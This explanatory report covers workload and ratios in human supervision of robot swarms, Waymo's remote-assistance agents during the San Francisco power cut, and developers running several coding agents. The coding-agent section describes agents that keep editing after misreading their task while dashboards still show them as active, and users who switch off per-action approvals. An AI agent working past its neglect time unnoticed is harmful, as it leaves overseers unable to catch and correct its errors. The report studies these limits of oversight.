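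Both commanders had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017, and used the headset for several hours a week. Even so, one was overloaded in 4.8 per cent of estimates and the other in 1.7 per cent. Their shifts differed, so the difference in overload doesn't show that one was better at the job. With only two participants, both experts, the study can show that the job is possible, but not how well a newly trained soldier would do it.

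### What the commander could not control

Commanding robots in groups worked best when no particular robot had to do a particular task. Both commanders said choosing individual vehicles increased their workload. One called it tedious and error-prone, and said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. Guiding a rover to a hazard could require placing a marker within two feet of the right spot while allowing for errors in the rover's reported position.

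In one early shift with both real and virtual vehicles, the software would assign either kind to a task. So the commander had to select only virtual drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety spotters.

The commander also had little direct evidence of what a robot was doing. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor and the connection was limited. Robots inside buildings lost contact altogether. At one point the team was "flying blind," as one commander later put it, and kept issuing commands even though the position data was at least half a minute old.

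On 17 November, drones of the oldest model began falling soon after launch, probably because of the wind. The display was not updating at the time, and the commander could not order the other drones back until the data returned.

These problems matter most where someone is supposed to judge each robot's actions. Kolling and colleagues give the example of weapons that a person has to authorise one at a time. One command can send fifty armed drones to an area, but making fifty separate decisions to fire still takes fifty times as long as making one.

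### When it is better to wait

Launching many robots together usually left some blocking each other's paths. The commanders normally waited for the robots to clear the blockages themselves. On visitors' day, the commander stepped in earlier to get the swarm moving, which contributed to overload in the first five minutes.

Waiting can be even more important in a swarm in the stricter sense, where the group's behaviour emerges from each robot reacting to its neighbours. A new command can disrupt a movement that has not yet settled, so leaving the swarm alone may improve its performance. Researchers call this benefit *neglect benevolence*. The maze robots, by contrast, did worse the longer their operators neglected them.

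Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to search for targets with 40 simulated robots. Participants gave the swarm a direction, which each robot received with an error, often of tens of degrees. The robots then repeatedly averaged their headings with their neighbours' until the headings matched, but a new direction brought the errors back. Each participant did the task with no communication delay, with a 10-second delay each way, and with the same delay plus a display of the robots' predicted positions.

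| Condition | Direction commands | Connectedness of swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The delay made people give fewer commands, and the swarm held together better, but people also found fewer targets. Kolling and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence that frequent commands reduce performance, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. The results with the prediction display are better evidence for giving fewer commands, because people found nearly as many targets as they did without a delay while using about a third fewer commands.

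In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that waiting before intervening can be best for a class of systems governed by linear equations, and gave a method for calculating the best time to intervene.

A single robot shows how this can happen. Suppose it is 10 metres from its goal and its speed per second is always a tenth of the remaining distance, so it slows down as it gets closer. The operator now wants it to stop at a point 6 metres ahead on the same line. If the operator changes the goal immediately, the robot slows down and takes about 41 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of that point. If the operator waits, the robot keeps its higher speed towards the old goal and reaches the 6-metre point in about 9 seconds. Changing the goal at that moment stops it there.

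An operator can't easily see that moment in a swarm of dozens. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) tested people on a task where a swarm had to change from one shape to another. They found, in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing*, that people could learn to time their commands approximately right, and that a display showing how close the robots were to agreement could help.

### More recent trials

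Five years after the exercise at Fort Campbell, one person commanding a large group of drones was still not normal military practice. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that each US military drone needed at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. That month, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) announced a $100 million prize challenge for software that turns a commander's spoken or written intentions into instructions for many kinds of vehicle. The programme had moved forward by November, but the announcement reported in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) did not include how many vehicles one person had managed or how hard the work was.

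The British Army's trials were much smaller than OFFSET. Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, reported that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones and planned more for 2026 to 2027. In March, Chinese state television showed a far larger system, with one person apparently controlling a whole fleet. The system's command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96 drones, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, but all the information comes from state media and state-linked experts. None of these reports includes workload measurements to compare with those from Fort Campbell.

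Recent experiments support the idea that exceptions make group command hard. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), volunteers directed robots through a language model while sensors recorded the volunteers' heart rate and skin conductance. Both stayed fairly stable when the robots could carry out a task straight away, but rose when something needed for the task was missing and the volunteer had to send robots to look for an alternative.

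Sudden changes in swarm size can also cause difficulties. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and were asked which colour of drone had disappeared. They tended to rate their workload higher after a small drop in the number of drones than when the number had stayed the same, and they made more mistakes after a jump of eight or more. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could spot a missing drone, so the result may not apply to a commander who mostly assigns tasks. But at Fort Campbell the number of active robots could change by dozens within minutes, and a commander's workload may have depended on those changes as well as on the size of the swarm.

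## Remote assistance for Waymo's robotaxis

The commanders at Fort Campbell watched their robots and chose when to step in. Waymo's driverless taxis instead send a request to a remote operator when their software detects something ambiguous. The operator answers, then moves on to whichever car sends the next request. Waymo calls these human operators "agents". In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That ratio is not the number of cars one person can look after.

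### What happens when a car requests help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to roadworks where the cones are in an unusual pattern. The process has five steps:

1. The software sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. It goes to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of request.
2. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
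3. The agent answers the question, tells the car to use a particular lane, or proposes a path.
4. The software compares the advice with what it detects at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for the next request.

The software steers and brakes throughout. Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, described the system in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, citing a case in which a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", and the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February nobody had used it outside training. If a car remains stuck, roadside staff drive it away.

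The work varies a lot. Some requests only require the agent to check whether a car is empty or clean. Collisions and dealings with the police go to a more experienced team in the United States. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute more, while talking to Waymo, to switch off the self-driving system and move it. A few such cases can take as much of the agents' time as dozens of simple questions.

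Agents do not watch the cars between requests. In the 2008 drone experiment, problems that operators had not noticed caused most of the waiting. Waymo avoids this by having the car detect problems and request help, but a car that misreads a situation without detecting any uncertainty sends no request. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet in November 2026 after cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Agents may never be alerted to mistakes like these.

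### Why 43 cars per agent is not fan-out

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which covered more than four million miles and 400,000 rides a week. That is a staffing ratio of about 43 cars per agent on duty. Because agents work in shifts, Waymo must employ considerably more than the 70 remote operators that KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported.

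The 3,000 cars are not all on the road at once either. Together they drive four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles each hour on average. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, about 1,190 are driving at a typical moment, or 17 for each agent. The speed is a guess, but at 15 miles an hour there would still be only 23 for each agent.

An agent handles a single request from a car and may never deal with that car again, so no agent has 17 cars to look after. To estimate fan-out, we need to know how often a request reaches an agent and how long the agent spends on it. Waymo keeps the request rate confidential and gives only a vague figure for the time. Multiplying the number of requests per hour by the hours each one takes gives the average number of busy agents. The table shows this calculation for invented values, again with cars averaging 20 miles an hour. Fan-out comes from the 2003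 formula, with the driving time between requests as neglect time.

| Miles between requests | Agent's time per request | Agents busy, on average | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 seconds | 79 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 seconds | 20 | 61 |
| 20 | 60 seconds | 20 | 61 |
| 20 | 15 seconds | 5 | 241 |
| 50 | 15 seconds | 2 | 601 |

Waymo's figures rule out only the first row, which would take more than 70 agents. The other rows are all consistent with 70 agents and 3,000 cars, although their fan-out varies tenfold. A company would also want more agents than it needs on average, to cover rush hours and emergencies.

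Anyone using the request rate would still have to decide which requests to count. The software may resolve a question while an agent is still studying the video, so counting every request would overstate the work, but counting only answered requests would leave out the time the agent had already spent. A rate per ride would also be misleading because empty cars can need help too, and Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

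McNamara reasonably argues that the raw number of requests is not material to how well the system drives, since a car may request help even when it could confidently proceed. The rate of requests still matters for staffing, because a cautious request takes up an agent's time just as a necessary one does.

### Shared pools and simultaneous requests

Sharing requests among all the agents greatly reduces waiting. Suppose that requests arrive at random, each takes 30 seconds on average, and agents are busy 70 per cent of the time. If each agent served a separate group of cars, 70 per cent of requests would have to wait, and the average wait across all requests would be 70 seconds. In a single pool of 70 agents, only about 3 requests in 1,000 would have to wait, according to a standard queueing formula, because an average of 49 agents would be busy and all 70 would very rarely be busy at once.

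This works only if cars need help independently. The same 70 agents can finish at most 140 requests a minute, and in this example they normally receive 98. If a power cut or a storm raises that to 200, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After five minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than two minutes to reach an agent. When the rate returns to normal, the agents need another seven minutes to catch up.

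A real surge could be worse because agents are allowed to answer only the types of request they are certified to handle, so fewer than 70 may be able to help. If the pool handles requests from every city in order of arrival, a problem in San Francisco also delays cars in Phoenix. The backlog is limited only because a car that is already stuck waiting sends no further requests.

### The San Francisco power cut

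On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations, a form of management by consent, as a precaution early in its deployment.

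At a hearing in January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission a fuller account. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because of power failures at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above the usual volume and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions because the software doesn't let them cross until an agent answers. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

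Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve it. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. The figure of more than 1,500 is the number of stops, though KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both described it as the number of stalled robotaxis.

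Waymo said only that response times were longer than typical. At a hearing in March, its representatives would not say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators the fleet had, SFCTA reported. At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, as KTVU reported in *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge.

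Some stalled cars also trapped others. Writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that someone may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam. An agent who takes the next request in the queue and sees only that car's surroundings will have trouble doing this. The pool is efficient because agents treat each car as a separate problem, but in a jam, whether one car can move depends on the others.

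Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. Waymo's account mostly supports him. The company was still using a precaution from the early days of its service, and almost an hour passed between the surge and the decision to suspend rides. Missy Cummings, who led the missile and drone experiments of 2007–2008, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that governments need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

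Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo manager told the March hearing that the company can also mark a whole area as having a power cut, so cars there no longer need to contact an agent at a dark light. Marking the area is a better remedy than adding agents because it prevents the requests, but it works only for causes Waymo has foreseen. After an earthquake, cars might encounter rubble, closed bridges and people directing traffic by hand, and no single message to the fleet could deal with all of that.

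Waymo would need more people quickly in such cases. Its managers said the company can add agents as demand rises, but could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. Myrna Melgar, a city supervisor, told KQED that the support system was adequate for day-to-day work but not for a disaster. Waymo had told the commission in January that it has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call for major incidents. These staff coordinate and support the company's response, but Waymo did not say that they could answer requests from cars.

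### What the other companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Markey had asked seven companies how they use remote operators. Their replies are the best public comparison of these systems, though every company withheld its request rate. This is what Waymo's six competitors said about their operators' powers and about limiting workload or the effects of delay:

| Company | What remote operators may do | Limits on workload or delay |
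|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | A truck that gets no answer pulls over |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | Operators take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | If remote help fails, the car stays put and staff may go to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | A car that loses its connection goes to a safe state |
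| Tesla | Advise, change the route, nudge the car, or briefly drive it | Operators take cases from a queue |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Fewer robotaxis in service when operators are too busy |

Zoox's approach deals most directly with overload. The company tracks in real time how busy its operators are. If necessary, it brings in more operators, transfers requests to another centre, or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers. If Waymo had reduced its service in San Francisco soon after 5 pm, fewer cars would have been waiting at dark junctions. But a company has to reduce service early, because cars already on the road can still send requests.

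Aurora depends least on a quick response from remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that a truck's safety should not be affected if nobody responds, since the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. But a car in a city may have nowhere to pull over, and a stop that is safe for its passengers can still block an ambulance.

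Tesla is the only one of the seven that reported letting operators drive a car remotely in service. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla describes this as a last resort, for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive.

An operator who is driving one car cannot help another, so even occasional remote driving can reduce fan-out. Suppose an ordinary request takes 15 seconds and remote driving takes five minutes. If one case in a hundred needs driving, the average rises only to about 18 seconds. If one in ten does, the average rises to about 44 seconds, and each operator can support roughly a third as many cars as with no remote driving. Tesla has not disclosed how often its operators drive cars remotely.

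### The senator's criticisms

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the inquiry, criticises the companies most strongly for their secrecy. Markey argues that the public cannot judge how autonomous the cars are without knowing how often people help them. May Mobility had replied that such numbers aren't comparable because no standard definition exists, and Waymo had said that publishing them would help its competitors. A regulator could answer May Mobility's objection by writing a definition. Waymo's objection is harder to dismiss, but a regulator could collect the figures in confidence.

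Motional said in its reply that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6 per cent by 2026. The cars have evidently improved at avoiding obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

Markey also objects that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They hold Philippine rather than American driving licences, and a message takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between them and a car, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and that the car never depends on an agent to avoid a collision. The extra tenth of a second is a small part of an exchange that lasts several seconds, though it would matter a great deal if agents drove the cars remotely. The agents' knowledge of American roads seems a more serious concern, because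 they answer questions about what signs and signals mean.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigated a case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent had given the car incorrect information. Markey cites this against the companies' assurance that their software would reject dangerous advice. Software can reject a path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but it has much less to check an answer against when it could not settle the question itself. Markey raises the possibility that the agent had no American licence or saw delayed video, but he offers no evidence of either.

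### Rules on ratios and response times

In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines that limit each remote safety operator to three driverless taxis. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 operators for 3,000 cars in service, or about 400 for the 1,190 or so that may be driving at a typical moment. The rule is crude because a company can't use fewer operators by making cars that need less help. But it limits delays when one problem affects many cars at once. If all of an operator's cars need 30 seconds of help each at the same moment, the last one waits one minute with three cars per operator and eight minutes with 17.

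California instead regulates response time. Since 1 July 2026, state law has required companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds, but each company can decide how many people that takes. The requirement covers the hotline on which a dispatcher waited 53 minutes, but not the requests that cars send to agents. Response times on an ordinary day are a poor test of compliance, because the hotline failed only in an emergency.

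Members of Congress have proposed national rules. In May, the leaders of the House transportation committee released a bill that would require driverless trucks' remote staff to work in the United States (FreightWaves, *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would set standards for keeping driverless vehicles out of the way of emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

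Waymo's service has since grown. In September it provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, Hubbard reports, compared with 400,000 across all its cities in February. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, about 50% more than the February fleet. Dividing that by February's 70 agents would give 64 cars per agent, but the figures are nine months apart, and McNamara had told Markey that staffing would change as the cars needed less help per mile.

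## Developers running several coding agents

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are programs in which a language model reads and edits files, runs commands and tests the result. A developer running several of them works much as the maze operators did, giving one agent an instruction and then turning to the next. An agent's question goes to the developer who gave it the task and waits if that developer is busy with another agent, whereas a Waymo car's question goes to whichever remote operator is free.

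### Between one prompt and the next

When a developer sends a request, the model reads it along with the session so far. It then either replies or calls a tool, for example to open a file or run the tests. The tool's output goes back to the model, which chooses the next step, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. On average, a request led to about 9 model calls and 11 tool calls.

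The average request ran for 4.3 minutes, but half finished within 38 seconds, and one in a hundred took 44 minutes or more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a similar median for Claude Code, about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the time that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

How much an agent does per prompt depends partly on who writes the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do in a session, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A prompt from someone who seemed expert in the subject set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. The gap appeared within every kind of work, so it probably doesn't arise only because experts choose different tasks. The maze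 races left less room for such differences because everyone gave the same simple kind of command.

### Why developers start a second agent

A ten-minute wait is worth filling, unlike one of 38 seconds. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several sessions, and found that they usually did so to fill idle time while one agent worked. One developer recalled doing nothing while code compiled, but with five or six agents running was now "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

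Three sessions at once was the most common arrangement, reported by eight of the 14 developers, and most worked with two to four. Each developer's maximum ranged from three to eight. One also described working differently, by sending small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers estimated that they spent 45 per cent of their coding time with several sessions, 49 per cent with one, and 6 per cent without AI.

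Long and colleagues recruited people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions, so these are the habits of enthusiasts. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of survey respondents used agents at work, up from 31 per cent the year before. But most people who use an agent still use one at a time. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, counted overlapping runs in Codex during one week in June. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time for more than 30 seconds, and most of the others never went above two.

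Among OpenAI's own staff, by contrast, only 11 per cent ran one agent at a time all week, and 29 per cent had five or more running at some point. Staff have no limits on usage and know the models well, so it is hard to say whether skill, cost or the type of work explains the gap. The figures reflect each person's busiest moment of the week. Employees near the top of the range ran agents for a total of about 71 hours in a day, an average of three around the clock. They must have been asleep for some of that time, so the number of agents running is a poor guide to the number someone is supervising.

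Engineers' own accounts are even weaker evidence. The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend* mentions an Anthropic engineer who had a few agents running throughout an interview and felt more productive as a result. Neither this account nor the one about 20 cloud sessions shows how much of the agents' work was usable.

### What gets harder with each session

All 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed said that running sessions in parallel created extra work. Two agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes, so 11 of the 14 divided the code or the tasks beforehand to keep agents apart. One found that sorting out overlapping work took longer than doing the jobs one after the other would have. Another said parallel work became useful only when a project had enough room for tasks that didn't overlap. A developer may have attention to spare but no separate task for another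 agent, which is the same task saturation the maze researchers described.

A developer who returns to a session has to remember what it was for. One developer, after concentrating on a second window, could not remember or find the instructions given in the first. Half of the group kept written notes of decisions and results, which they could reread and also give to the agent. These notes reduce the context switching that Olsen and Goodrich described.

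The developers also had trouble noticing when an agent needed them, as the drone operators of 2008 had with their drones. They arranged windows side by side and watched for a spinner to stop, but an agent could still wait a long time before anyone saw its question. They missed questions and errors most consistently, though both needed a prompt response.

### Six tickets in twenty minutes

Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to help with these problems. Before work starts, it uses a language model to identify tasks that would change the same files or depend on one another, and proposes which agent should do each task and in what order. While the agents work, it records each session and shows all the sessions on one dashboard, where a card blinks when an agent has a question. The developer still answers in that agent's window.

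Sixteen other developers from the company tried ParallelPilot. Nearly all rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at parallel work. Each spent up to 20 minutes on a simple dating app and up to 20 on a shopping app, using the tool for only one of them. The researchers varied the order and which app was paired with the tool. Each app came with six tickets, each a short written description of a change to make. Without the tool, participants could still open several sessions of GitHub's Copilot, plan with it and keep notes.

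| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Peak number of agents | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

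The differences in the first five rows were statistically significant, and those in the last two were not. People got through 63 per cent more tickets per minute and were much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but they did not feel significantly more in control.

Participants did not have to review the code, merge it or manage requests to add it to a shared project. The researchers checked that each ticket reported as complete matched a change in the code, a much lower standard than a company would apply before using that code. Reviewing takes some of the attention needed to supervise agents, so someone who ran three agents in this experiment might manage fewer in ordinary work.

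The peak of 3.25 is an average of the highest number each person reached, perhaps only briefly, so it isn't a measured limit either. The tickets also held it down. Two of the six changed the same file and another two had to be done in order, so no more than four could sensibly run at once. With the tool, 14 of the 16 people finished all six tickets and ran out of work. Finding a limit would require testing several team sizes, as Crandall and Cummings did with robots.

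It is also unclear which part of the tool helped. The peak number of agents rose by 41 per cent, less than the rise in tickets per minute, so extra agents probably weren't the whole explanation. ParallelPilot planned the work as well as displaying it, and people watched a five-minute video on how to organise parallel sessions before using it. Those who worked without the tool first did so before seeing the video. Six of the eight people who used the tool first said they applied what they had learned in their later session without it, for example by asking which tasks would change the same file. A short lesson in planning might produce part of the gain without any dashboard.

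The participants' comments suggest why control did not improve. A blinking card shows that an agent needs help, but the developer still has to understand the code well enough to give it. Some participants said checking each session by hand had kept its details fresh in their minds, and that they lost this when the tool did the tracking. One admitted to "not thinking as hard". If they are right, the dashboard helps developers find the right agent faster but may make them slower to solve its problem. With only 16 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in control.

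### Fan-out terms for a software agent

The terms from robotics carry over roughly as follows:

| Term | Meaning for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Activity time | From a prompt until the agent stops because it has finished, has a question or has hit an error |
| Neglect time | How long the agent can work alone before the result falls below an acceptable standard |
| Interaction time | Reading what the agent did, deciding what it should do next and writing the prompt |
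| Waiting time | From the moment the agent needs attention until the developer turns to it |

Activity time is easy to find in agents' logs, but interaction time is much harder to find because the logs don't separate it from waiting. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the median gap before the developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one gap in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. A gap may include reading and thinking, but also a lunch break or time spent on another agent.

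We can still see how much depends on it. An agent normally does nothing while the developer reads its work and writes the next prompt, so the average number of agents working is activity time divided by interaction time. The number in the developer's rotation is one higher. Taking the average run of 4.3 minutes and ignoring queues gives these results:

| Interaction time | Agents working, on average | Agents in rotation |
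|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| 1 minute | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 minutes | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 minutes | 1.1 | 2.1 |

An interaction time of two minutes would fit the interviews, where three sessions was the most common number. This may be a coincidence, since the logs come from different people and a few very long runs raise the average. With a typical 38-second run and a two-minute interaction, the number in rotation is only 1.3, because the first agent finishes long before the developer is done with the second.

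Parallel agents therefore make most sense for long tasks. Several of the developers interviewed already worked this way, following one main task closely and checking others later. Long tasks are also becoming more common. Johnston and colleagues used a language model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1 to 25.6 per cent. An agent may finish such a request much faster than a person would.

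A better display can shorten the interaction instead. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that people took an average of 44.0 seconds to answer questions about what an agent had done when they used *VibeTrace*, a tool that turns an agent's log into a diagram, and 99.7 seconds when they used an ordinary log. If the developer needs another minute to decide what to do and write the prompt, and each run lasts 4.3 minutes, the diagram would raise the average number of working agents from 1.6 to 2.5.

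Permission settings also affect how long an agent can work alone. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which is management by consent, so even a capable agent can work alone only until its next request. Anthropic found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had moved towards management by exception, which works only if the person is watching, and someone with five agents can't watch each of them closely.

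### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

An agent that has stopped to ask a question can usually wait safely because its files and conversation stay as they were. A robotaxi that stops at a dark junction, by contrast, may block an ambulance. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, agents spent 92 per cent of total session time waiting for the person, or 64 per cent if each gap is capped at an hour. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports the same pattern in one day's records from commercial agents, including 35,037 sessions with a coding agent.

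When an agent waits for its developer, the task finishes later, and after a long pause the model may have to process the whole conversation again, which costs money. An agent that stops halfway through an update to a live website could also do real damage. But in most cases, a developer who takes on too many agents only loses time. Because waiting is usually harmless, the number of open sessions isn't a meaningful measure of supervision, since someone can leave 20 open overnight without supervising any of them.

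A more serious difference is that an agent may keep working after it has gone wrong. When a maze robot reached a dead end, it visibly stopped making progress. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task keeps editing files and running tests, and a dashboard shows it as active. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes but misreads the instructions after five. Its activity time is 30 minutes, but its neglect time is five. A developer who checks after ten minutes loses five minutes of the agent's work, while one who waits until the end loses 25 and may also have to undo the changes.

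Robots could also go astray, but the maze researchers could always measure how far each one was from its goal. There is no such measure for a half-finished program, so neither the developer nor the agent can tell when the neglect time has run out. ParallelPilot's dashboard checks for completed work, errors, questions and stuck agents, but an agent working steadily on the wrong plan shows none of these signs. People do catch some cases. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of interruptions by cause, and the largest share, 32 per cent, were made to supply missing technical context or correct a mistake.

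The agent could avoid some of these mistakes by asking first. But each question takes the attention of a person who may be supervising several other agents, so the number one person can supervise depends partly on when the agents ask.

### Asking early or trying alone

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that work for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either answer might already be in the project's files. Each agent can search for its answer, ask the person, or work on parts of the job that don't depend on the answer.

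Their mathematical model makes these assumptions:

- Each agent has one task, which lacks one piece of information and may also include other work that can go ahead without it.
- Time passes in equal periods. In each one, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of other work, or wait.
- The person is available in any given period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question per period.
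- A question stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws it.
- Every answer is correct, whether it comes from the person or from the records.

Each period of delay carries a penalty, as does each search, each question sent and each answer given. A central program has access to all the probabilities and is designed to minimize the expected total penalty.

Searching becomes less promising each time it fails, because the information may not be in the records at all. If it is there with probability *p*, and one search then finds it with probability α, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is

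pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With *p* at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the chance is 30 per cent for the first search, 21 per cent for the second and about 4 per cent for the fifth. An agent that has already asked, and has nothing else to do, should keep searching while the person is away as long as

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of one period's delay ÷ probability that the person is available) > cost of a search.

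If the penalty is 1 for an answer, 1 for a period of delay and 0.1 for a search, and the person is available half the time, the agent should search up to five times.

Whether an agent should ask in the first place depends on what other work it has. Assume the same costs as before, with sending a question also costing 1, and a 50 per cent chance that the records contain the answer, in which case one search finds it. If an agent with no other work searches first, the first period costs 1.1. Half the time, the search finds the answer. Otherwise, sending the question costs 1, the answer costs 1 and the delay costs an average of 2, so the expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1. The other totals are calculated in the same way, and the agent that asks first also searches if the person is away.

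| Agent's other work | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search for the answer before asking the person. An agent with other work should ask first, even though it needs the answer less urgently, because a search would delay that work, which it can continue while waiting for the person. Asking first raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent.

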